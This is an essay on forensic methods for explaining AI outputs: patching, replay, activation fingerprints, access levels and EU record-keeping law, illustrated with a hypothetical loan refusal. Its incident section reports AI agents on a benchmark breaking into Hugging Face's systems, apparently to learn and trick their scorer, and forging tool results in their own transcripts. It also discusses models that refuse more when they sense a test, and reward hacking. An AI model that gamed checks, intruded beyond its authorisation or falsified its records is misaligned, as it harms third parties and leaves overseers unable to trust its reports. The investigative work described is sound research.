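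Kamath and colleagues may have seen the same effect. In a test where Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after "Aunt", they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop it from doing so. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that other heads had been compensating but leave a proper test to later work. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also found redundant paths in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit for choosing between names.

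Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation after ablation in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, so an investigator can't correct for it with a fixed factor. Part of it didn't require a backup head, because it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual vector after the ablation has changed its length.

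Redundancy therefore limits what a negative result can show, for heads as well as for repeated passages of text. An investigator has to test a head together with others before concluding that it played no part in the decision, and 1,024 heads already form more than 500,000 possible pairs.

### Patching a direction can open an unused path

Researchers often patch a single direction within a vector because they think it represents one concept. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a path the model was not using.

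A vector with three entries is enough to show how. The first entry is 2 if the applicant missed payments and −2 if he didn't, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in both runs, although later layers would respond to it if it changed. The third also switches between 2 and −2, and carries the real effect. The lead of "decline" over "approve" is

d = third entry + 2 × second entry

The original vector is (2, 0, 2), which gives a lead of 2. The contrast vector is (−2, 0, −2), which gives −2.

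Now the investigator takes the original run and patches only the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0). The original has (1, 1, 0) along this direction and the contrast has (−1, −1, 0). Swapping them changes (2, 0, 2) to (0, −2, 2), and the lead becomes 2 − 4 = −2. The patch produces the full effect without changing the third entry, even though patching the first or second entry alone leaves the lead unchanged. It works only because the first entry distinguishes the files and the second affects the output, although the result makes the diagonal look like the direction that represents missed payments.

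Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in real language models, in a task about choosing the right name and in factual recall. They also gave an example of successful subspace patching, guided by earlier work on the circuit. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

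The reply affects how often to expect the problem, but the three-entry example is still valid. An investigator who searches 4,096 dimensions for a direction that reverses one loan decision will probably find one. She should test it on other loan files and, as in the example, separate the part that affects later layers from the part that doesn't. Patching the whole vector is safer in this respect because the inserted vector comes from a real run.

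### Several circuits for the same behaviour

An experiment can confirm one circuit without ruling out another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they started from possible algorithms and looked for them in the activations, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

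In the loan model, two heads might each be enough to produce "decline". A circuit containing either head alone would then pass the test of reproducing the output, so an investigator who stops after finding the first could report it as the mechanism. If both heads were active in the disputed run, a better account would name both and say that either was sufficient.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it, and that finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria. The first standard seems reasonable for a complaint, because two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention the investigator cares about may differ in ways that matter to a researcher but not to the applicant. Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks because nobody could list every circuit in a language model,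 but larger models probably have more alternative explanations.

### A confirmed mechanism for one output

An experiment can confirm a claim about mechanism only for a particular contrast and a particular set of interventions. For the loan file, the claim might be that two named heads carried most of the effect on "decline" of having "missed" in the file instead of "early". The investigator would first have to show that changing the word changes the output. Patching the two heads should then reproduce most of that change in the "early" run and remove most of it in the "missed" run, while patching other heads should not. If later heads compensate, she should report the results both with and without holding them fixed.

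An intermediate step needs its own test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes work by Hanna and Ameisen on whether models plan rhyming words in advance. They set two conditions that could prove the idea wrong. The features had to predict the word before the model wrote it, and they had to causally affect which word it wrote. A "credit risk" step in the loan model should meet similar conditions. It should appear before the output and respond to the missed payments, and altering it should change the decision in the predicted direction. The investigator should write down that prediction before running the experiment.

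A successful prediction would also meet the first of Madsen and colleagues' two conditions for faithfulness. The second, their training condition, is harder to meet because a patched run combines activations from two files in a way that a real file may never produce.

A general account of the model would also have to describe which heads handle missed payments across different applicants, file formats and wordings, and when other heads take over. Gao and colleagues note that causal effects measured at single components are hard to combine into such an account. Even simple behaviour can be spread over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the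 other rhymes or the transcoder had failed to capture the planning.

The applicant's complaint doesn't depend on a general account of how the model decides. If the effect passed through the two heads in his case, that remains true even if it passes through other heads in the next. The bank's engineer does need a general account, because repairing these two heads might reverse this decision while the model still rejects similar applicants through other parts of the model.

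## Engineering tests of replay and of compact records

Patching experiments need the activations of the disputed run. If the bank didn't store them, an investigator can recompute them by replay, which means running the saved input and output tokens through the same weights again. On real hardware the recomputed numbers differ slightly from the originals, and engineers have measured how much this matters. They have also developed records of a few bytes per token that can show whether a replay used the right model.

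### One pass over the saved tokens

A model processes its whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. A replay needs only prefill, because the investigator can append the saved output to the prompt and process everything together. The mask ensures each position uses the same earlier tokens as before. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing, so a replay usually takes less computing time than the original run.

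The investigator needs the exact weights, the tokenizer, the full context (including any system prompt, tool definitions and retrieved documents) and the tokens that the model wrote. Suppose a newer version of the loan system writes a 500-token rationale before its decision. If she saved only the prompt and regenerated the rationale, sampling might produce a different first word. The model would then continue from different text, and its activations would belong to a rationale that the applicant never received.

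Once the tokens are saved, the random seed matters much less, because activations depend on which tokens came before and not on how the software chose them. The seed can still show whether chance tipped the decision. Karvonen and colleagues explain that most modern serving software picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), and gᵢ is a random number determined by the seed. Take T = 1 and logits of 5.0 for "decline" and 4.4 for "approve". With random numbers of 0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 5.3 and 4.9, so the output is "decline". With 0.1 and 0.9 they would have been 5.1 and 5.3, and the applicant would have got his loan. Without the seed, the investigator could still report that "decline" had a probability of a little over 60%.

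### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that the order varies mainly because servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics chip, divide long sums among the chip's cores differently depending on the batch's size. The last digits of the applicant's activations therefore depend on how busy the server was. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating one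 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives identical results every time.

The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. It then replaced the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The improved deterministic version therefore took 62% longer than the standard software, though the lab had not optimised its code heavily. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)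 describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for another serving program.

Replaying a run can change the last digits of the attention results, even on an idle server with the same chip. The original run computed the 1,000th token with 999 earlier tokens already in its cache, whereas a replay processes all of them at once, and ordinary kernels may split the attention sum differently in these two cases. The lab avoids this by splitting the earlier tokens into blocks of a fixed size, so that a thousand tokens, for example, always form three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

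Even batch-invariant kernels are guaranteed to give identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can change a model's responses significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

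### Numerical drift and changed tokens

In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City". Small numerical differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change a token when two candidates are almost tied, and the texts then diverge.

Saved tokens prevent a replay from branching off like this. If the recomputed logit for "New" is slightly higher than the one for "Queens", the recorded token, the investigator uses "Queens" anyway and continues. The replay then differs from the original only by numerical drift. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found that this drift grows along a text because later positions use cached values that already contain errors, but that the growth is moderate.

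Karvonen and colleagues replayed saved texts with the original seed and checked which token the sampler would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the choices matched the record, but a long answer gives many chances for a mismatch. If each choice had a 98% chance of matching, independent of the others, a rerun from the prompt alone would reproduce the whole 500-token rationale only about four times in 100,000.

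For most questions about the loan decision, drift would be harmless. If the lead of "decline" over "approve" changes from 0.60 to 0.59, a patching effect of 3.0 is still convincing. If the lead was only 0.005, the replay might put "approve" ahead, and the investigator should report a near tie. Lists of active features are more sensitive to drift, since a feature just above the threshold in the original run can fall below it in the replay.

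Other differences are too large to count as drift. A mixture-of-experts model has several MLPs, called experts, in a layer and sends each token to only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch, because each expert has limited capacity. A replay that sends "missed" to a different expert applies different weights to it. Precision can also cause a mismatch. If the bank saved memory by serving a copy of the model with 4-bit weights, replaying the 16-bit original would reconstruct a computation that never took place. The operator should therefore record the number format, chip and software version with every run, and preferably the chosen experts too.

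### Fingerprints of activations

After replaying the file, an investigator needs a small sample of the original activations to check whether she used the same model and settings, because she can't tell from the result alone. TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, takes the 128 largest entries of a last-layer vector for every 32 new tokens. It uses large entries because rounding affects them least.

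Storing 128 positions and values directly would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, just as two points determine a straight line. Its 128 coefficients and one additional number take 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for the complete last-layer vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. To check a run, the investigator recomputes the activations, finds their largest entries and compares them with the values from the polynomial.

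The test allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. It also limits smaller differences in the remaining digits. In honest runs with different chips and attention kernels, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when someone had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when a different model was used. The method also detected when a run had used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

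Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests, but they chose the limits after analysing error statistics from the same experiments, so the result may not hold under new conditions. They expect difficulties with 8-bit computation, small changes to a prompt and light fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. A classifier calibrated on honest runs can detect it from the stored values.

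Karvonen and colleagues proposed a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. It multiplies an activation a by a random matrix P, which the operator and the investigator both generate from a shared seed, and stores only the result. The investigator does the same with the replayed activation â and measures the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

P might reduce 4,096 entries to 8. Random projections like this roughly preserve distances between vectors, so a large difference between activations nearly always shows up in the fingerprints. Two output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Detecting an 8-bit cache, a subtler change, took more data. The table gives the bytes per token needed for a detection score of at least 0.999 (1 is perfect), with fewer than 1% of honest runs raising an alarm.

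| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of chip | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of chip | 7.25 | 32 |

The last row shows how much harder it is to detect a small change when the investigator uses different hardware. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was noisier than the others. Running it in different software produced differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so an investigator should use the bank's own software if she can.

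These methods are already used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on text that strangers' computers generated. The project used TOPLOC to check the computers' work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it.

### What a matching fingerprint establishes

Both teams designed their fingerprints to show which model and settings produced an output, not why the model produced it, and the stored numbers are of little use for explaining why. A random projection from 4,096 entries to 8 keeps on average only 0.2% of the squared length of any given direction, so a probe for self-employment would have almost no signal to detect. The fingerprints help indirectly, because a match lets the investigator trust the replay, and the replay gives her all the activations she needs for experiments.

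A match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the model over it, and store valid fingerprints. A bank employee could change "approve" to "decline" this way. The seed offers some protection if nobody could choose it afterwards. With totals of 5.1 for "decline" and 5.3 for "approve", the sampler would have picked "approve", so a recorded "decline" is 0.2 below the winning total.

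Karvonen and colleagues turned this shortfall into a second test, Token-DiFR, which needs no stored activations. It averages the shortfall over many tokens and detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but it typically needs 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. Even a wrongly configured model often chooses the right token more than 95% of the time. Token-DiFR can therefore audit a bank's loan system over many files, but it can show very little about a single one-word decision.

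### Rebuilding activations from saved transcripts

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used replay to find out why reasoning models sometimes write that they are probably being tested, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. This matters for safety tests because a model may refuse harmful requests more often when a prompt looks like a test than it would in ordinary use. The main experiments used the open reasoning model QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3, another open model.

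For QwQ-32B, the researchers had saved each turn's messages, tool definitions and written reasoning, along with the number of input tokens. They rebuilt each prompt with the original template and kept the version whose token count matched the saved one. This is a weak check, because swapping "missed" for "early" in the loan file, for example, would leave the count unchanged. Saving the token IDs would have removed the uncertainty.

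Another language model marked the sentences in QwQ-32B's reasoning that raised the possibility of a test. Feng and colleagues then replayed the transcripts and compared the activations of each of QwQ-32B's 1,769,472 MLP neurons in those sentences with its activations in the rest of the reasoning. For each neuron and each of the two groups of tokens, they saved only the sum of the activations, the sum of their squares and the number of tokens, which is enough to calculate the means and variances.

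For example, if a neuron has values of 3 and 5 at two tokens in the marked sentences, the record contains a sum of 8, a squared sum of 34 and a count of 2. The mean is 8/2 = 4 and the variance is 34/2 − 4² = 1. If the mean and variance elsewhere are both 1, the neuron's score, which is the difference in means divided by the typical spread, is (4 − 1)/1 = 3. At 8 bytes per number, the sums for all neurons take up about 57 MB, however many tokens the researchers process. Saving every neuron value for a single text of 10,000 tokens would take about 35 GB at 2 bytes each.

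These scores only identify neurons that are unusually active or inactive when the model mentions a test. To see whether the neurons cause such statements, Feng and colleagues had the models answer again while holding the highest-scoring neurons at their average value from the rest of the reasoning. Originally, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and the set of requests. Fixing 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reduced this share to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

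The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even when it had not mentioned a test in either condition. In those cases, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons, so the missing statements about tests can't explain the whole decrease. In a further experiment, the researchers left unchanged the neurons' contribution along a direction associated with refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, although the model still hardly ever mentioned tests. The researchers attribute only 4–10% of the decrease to the missing statements. The remaining 39–47% may come from an unspoken awareness of being tested or from other internal changes.

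The causal evidence is strong for statements about tests, because it includes a random control and comes from several models. It is weaker for unspoken awareness, which the researchers measured with a probe. Fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered the probe's score for the prompts about half as much as fixing the selected neurons did. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the selected neurons may respond to several unrelated things.

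The researchers' small record was sufficient because they had decided what to compare before making it. The record can't show which transcript a high value came from or whether two neurons were active together. A different question would need different sums, which the researchers could calculate only because they still had the transcripts and weights.

### The four tiers of the flight recorder

*The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* also relies on replay and divides its recording into four tiers. The essay describes no working system and contains no measurements, so any assessment has to be based on studies of similar records.

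Tier 0 contains a run number, the model version, the results of automatic checks and a hash of the input, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can run a model on a hash, so the essay is wrong to claim that a model checksum, tokenizer version, seed and input hash are enough to recompute all activations. The hash can confirm that a saved loan file is the right one, but it can't recover a lost file. Elsewhere the essay does list the exact tokens among the things to record. Adding them to Tier 0, which would take 40 KB for the loan file, would make the smallest tier the most useful one for explaining an output.

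The next tier adds sparse autoencoder features or the lengths of the activation vectors in each layer, to track changes in behaviour. The lengths carry no information about content. A feature list could suggest that the model had represented the missed payments, though its dictionary has errors and gaps. If replay is possible, the investigator can produce such a list later, perhaps with a better dictionary.

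Tier 2 stores means and variances or a low-dimensional projection at each token. Although the essay presents the tiers as increasing in detail, these numbers are harder to interpret than the features in Tier 1. The results for Activation-DiFR suggest that Tier 2 records could be used to check a replay, which the essay doesn't mention. A random projection of 8 numbers would be enough for many such checks.

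Tier 3 is full capture for a set number of steps after an alarm. If an agent tries to read confidential data, the computation that led to the attempt has already happened by the time recording starts. An ordinary "decline" would raise no alarm, and the complaint would arrive months later. Replay solves both problems, because the investigator can go back to any step whose tokens the operator saved. Tier 3 is therefore worth its storage only if there is some reason to expect replay to fail.

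The essay lists small differences between GPU runs as an open problem, along with storage, privacy, consent and the lack of a common format. Its best idea for explaining behaviour is a causal experiment, in which researchers weaken or remove features during a replay and see what changes.

### When replay is no longer possible

TianPan.co's blog post *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later* describes how the parts needed to reproduce a decision, such as one about a disputed loan, disappear. Providers typically retire a hosted model after 12 to 18 months, and staff edit the system prompt and rebuild the document index the software searches. If nobody saved the retrieved passages, the investigator may not know what the model read, even if she has the applicant's original file.

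A bank that uses a hosted model usually never had the weights, so only the provider can run a replay. After the provider deletes the weights, summaries are the only internal evidence left. For the summaries to be most useful, the operator has to calibrate attention totals and train probes, or save enough material for both, before the provider retires the model. Better still, while the model still runs, the operator could remove the main passages of important files from the input one at a time and store how the output changes.

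Legal duties to keep records can conflict with duties to delete them, so TianPan.co recommends keeping personal data in a store that allows deletion, and only hashes and references in the permanent log. Once the personal data is deleted, no one can replay the run. Keeping the complete activations would avoid the need for a replay, but someone may be able to recover the deleted text from them, which could defeat the purpose of deleting it. A single probe score reveals far less about the applicant, but it also provides far less information about the decision.

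Cost is rarely a good reason to avoid replaying a single case. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so replaying the loan file should cost a few cents, plus the work of extracting the activations. At that price, replaying a million files would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A probe that runs during normal operation adds very little computation, and if it flags one file in a thousand, replaying only the flagged files would cost tens of dollars.

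## Investigations of real incidents and the records they relied on

Replaying a disputed run requires both the model's weights and the text of the run, and after a real incident different organisations may hold them. In a dispute over a loan, for example, the bank has the loan file, the company that built the model has the weights, and a regulator may start with only the applicant's letter. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that an investigator's access should determine how she proceeds and how confident she can be in her conclusions.

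### Access to weights, logs or outputs

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, training data and training records. One with grey-box access has the prompts, logs, retrieved documents and records of the software's actions, but not the model. A company that builds a service on someone else's model usually has this level of access. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. Real cases often fall between these levels, for example when the investigator has the logs but not the system prompt.

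Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm, which has only its own records, finds that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. Meanwhile, the provider has updated the model. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or its input.

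These confidence levels are judgements about a made-up case. The article is a position paper, and its two authors acknowledge that they haven't evaluated their procedure on a set of real investigations. They also caution that internal methods such as probing and training-data attribution provide indications rather than proof, so the provider would need an experiment, such as retraining the model without the poisoned examples, to support its high confidence.

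More access helps with some questions more than others. A regulator who has the complete loan file and can still query the same version of the model could delete the missed payments from the file, run the model a hundred times on each version of the file and compare the decisions. That would be better evidence for input attribution than a probe score from the provider. She would need the weights to examine the model's internal state or test a mechanism. The bank's log would be more useful than the weights for finding out what input the model received.

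The regulator's experiment depends on using the same model that rejected the applicant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Activation fingerprints could provide part of this link, but only someone with the weights can check them.

### What disappears first

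Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that vanishes fastest first, so they copy a computer's memory before its disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems:

| Evidence, most volatile first | What an investigator can usually recover |
|---|---|
| Activations and key-value cache on the chip | Almost nothing, unless the operator set up recording beforehand |
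| The complete context that the model read | Everything if the serving software logged it, otherwise usually nothing |
| Network traffic and tool calls in progress | Only what someone was capturing at the time |
| Working memory of the serving computer | Some of it in principle, but the tools are immature |
| Serving logs | Usually all of them, if logging was on |
| The database of documents for retrieval | A current copy, which may have changed since the incident |
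| An agent's saved actions and memory | Whatever the software kept |
| Model weights | A stable copy, for those who hold the model |
| Training data and history | The most stable evidence, usually held by the original developer |

Evidence that lasts longer is often the most useful for explaining a cause, but the party harmed first is usually the least able to get it. The applicant can't inspect the model's weights, and the bank may not be able to either.

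Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most volatile evidence first. Replay suggests a different priority for a single output. An operator who can keep only the context or the activations should keep the context, because anyone with the weights can recompute the activations from it. The most useful evidence also depends on the question. Training data may show where a general bias came from, but not which line of a particular applicant's file counted against him.

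### Two companies with parts of the record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models that used software tools over many steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model had caused them.

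OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected their ordinary records to establish whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

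The alert that led to this discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Earlier alerts, on 27 June and 5 July, concerned activity before the attack, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A recorder that captured the full internal state for a day or two after each alert would have missed the whole attack.

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Their two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes down as it works) and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

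Both sources consisted of text and files, so the conclusions about the agents' reasoning are based on what the agents wrote, not on readings of their activations. The investigators couldn't query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their access didn't match any of the three levels, because they had a detailed record of the agents' reasoning but couldn't run experiments on that model. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could in principle replay parts of the incident later.

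### What the agents were trying to achieve

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues, however, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. Some had worked out how to generate the correct answer by another method, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had. Their mistaken belief was visible in their reasoning and messages, but probably would not have been in Hugging Face's server logs, which could show what the agents accessed.

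To count motives, the investigators used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
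| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two numbers are too close for Fortune's account to be simply wrong. But when the AI model labeled each agent with a single primary motive, the label was the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider these two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another run's transcript for either purpose. They also had no time to inspect the labels in detail. The evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

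Even accurate labels would only describe the reasons that agents wrote down. To test whether the belief about the scorer caused an agent to join, an investigator could return to the point just before it joined and run it several times, with and without telling it that the scorer checks only the final answer. If it joined equally often in both cases, the stated reason would have made little difference. This experiment requires access to the model, as does testing whether impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. That claim fits the transcripts well, but a comparison with solvable tasks could strengthen it.

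Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour originated. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of its training took place while agents were already using an earlier, unplanned message board. Both facts suggest possible causes, but neither shows which training examples mattered. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that such work could take weeks or months. Researchers would need the training records and earlier versions of the model, as well as transcripts of the attack.

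### Missing and forged records

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these gave an incomplete view. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Most of those transcripts were missing from the set. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the attack-related activity.

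OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. Some were already in the first set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest is missing because the agents' computing environments reset or transcripts broke off early.

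The investigators learned only from the larger set that agents had forged some tool results in their own transcripts. A transcript might show a command's output when the computer had never run that command. They found clear evidence of forgery in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the forgeries they found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

A forged result affects the four questions differently. The technique didn't let an agent see anything that was missing from its transcript, so the transcript still correctly recorded what the model had read, even where it was wrong about what the computer had done. Replaying the forged text would reproduce roughly the right activations. To find out what had happened on the computer, an investigator would need separate logs that the agent couldn't alter.

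Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of it had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. Some results also depended heavily on definitions. At least 20% of agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and about 50% had under looser ones.

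OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they note in the text. Their broad account of what happened is well supported, because they could follow messages from one agent to another. Their claims that something did not happen are weaker, because a search by an unreliable reader can miss rare cases.

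### How far to trust written reasoning

Written reasoning takes up little space and needs no decoder. It was also remarkably candid in the Hugging Face case, where one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although many were inclined to manipulate the record of their actions. One explanation they consider is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have had little reason to treat this text as something a scorer would read. Reasoning from a model rewarded for sounding innocent might deserve less trust.

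A model can disclose its actions and still omit what influenced its answer. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, when removing an article changed the forecast, the reasoning sometimes stayed about the same. But when the researchers added a misleading article, the model concealed that article's influence only 2.9% of the time.

These results are compatible because the first test measures whether the reasoning changes after evidence is removed, while the second measures whether the output mentions evidence the model was given. A false article may also stand out more than an ordinary one. If the loan model behaves the same way, its rationale will probably mention a recent bankruptcy but may not mention a small effect of the applicant's postcode.

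Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger forecasting model answer before writing any reasoning. A single pass through the model mostly recovered the answer and confidence it would give after reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped the model choose between candidate answers and produced a small but real gain in accuracy. A rationale can therefore mostly describe the case for an answer the model already favoured.

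This finding probably applies less to agents that work for days. A forecaster can reach a tentative answer in one pass, but an agent in a long task has to write down plans and results to use them many steps later, so the text is part of the process that produces its actions. An investigator would still have to edit the reasoning and continue the run to find out whether a particular sentence affected an action.

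### Internal readings as a second source

Activations could be most useful where the written reasoning doesn't address a question. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, rather than from automatic checks. The agents may not have been trying to hide from people, or they may not have written about it. Anthropic used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to study a similar question, whether the model recognised tests without saying so. Those descriptions were suitable for comparing conditions, but not for establishing what the model had recognised in one conversation.

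A similar study of the hacking agents would need replay and a reading that still worked on that particular model. Fel and colleagues show that training can make a reading less reliable. They used a probe for reward hacking (obtaining a reward without doing the task properly) as part of the training signal. The hacking decreased, but the original probe became much less reliable when training could also adjust the activations it measured. A newly trained linear probe could still detect the concept.

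A log of only the old probe's scores might therefore look harmless even though the activations still contained the information. An investigator who had the complete vectors or could replay the run could train a new probe, but would still have to test whether the model relied on the concept.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The law also affects how much evidence survives. The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its record-keeping duties cover the bank's loan model. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same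 minimum for deployers, such as the bank. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

Articles 26 and 73 deal with serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory loan refusal could qualify. The bank would have to inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must report the incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. Deaths and some other serious cases have shorter deadlines. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule could help preserve the model for a replay.

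None of the four articles mentions activations, attention weights or any other internal state. They also don't explicitly require a provider to save the exact input tokens of every decision, so a log could meet the general requirements and still lack what a replay needs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act doesn't define a way to prove which model version produced an output. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough if an applicant complains a year later.

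An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, a bank may keep more than the Act requires. But complete activations would hold the applicant's bank statements in another form, so the bank would have to protect and delete them as it would the statements.
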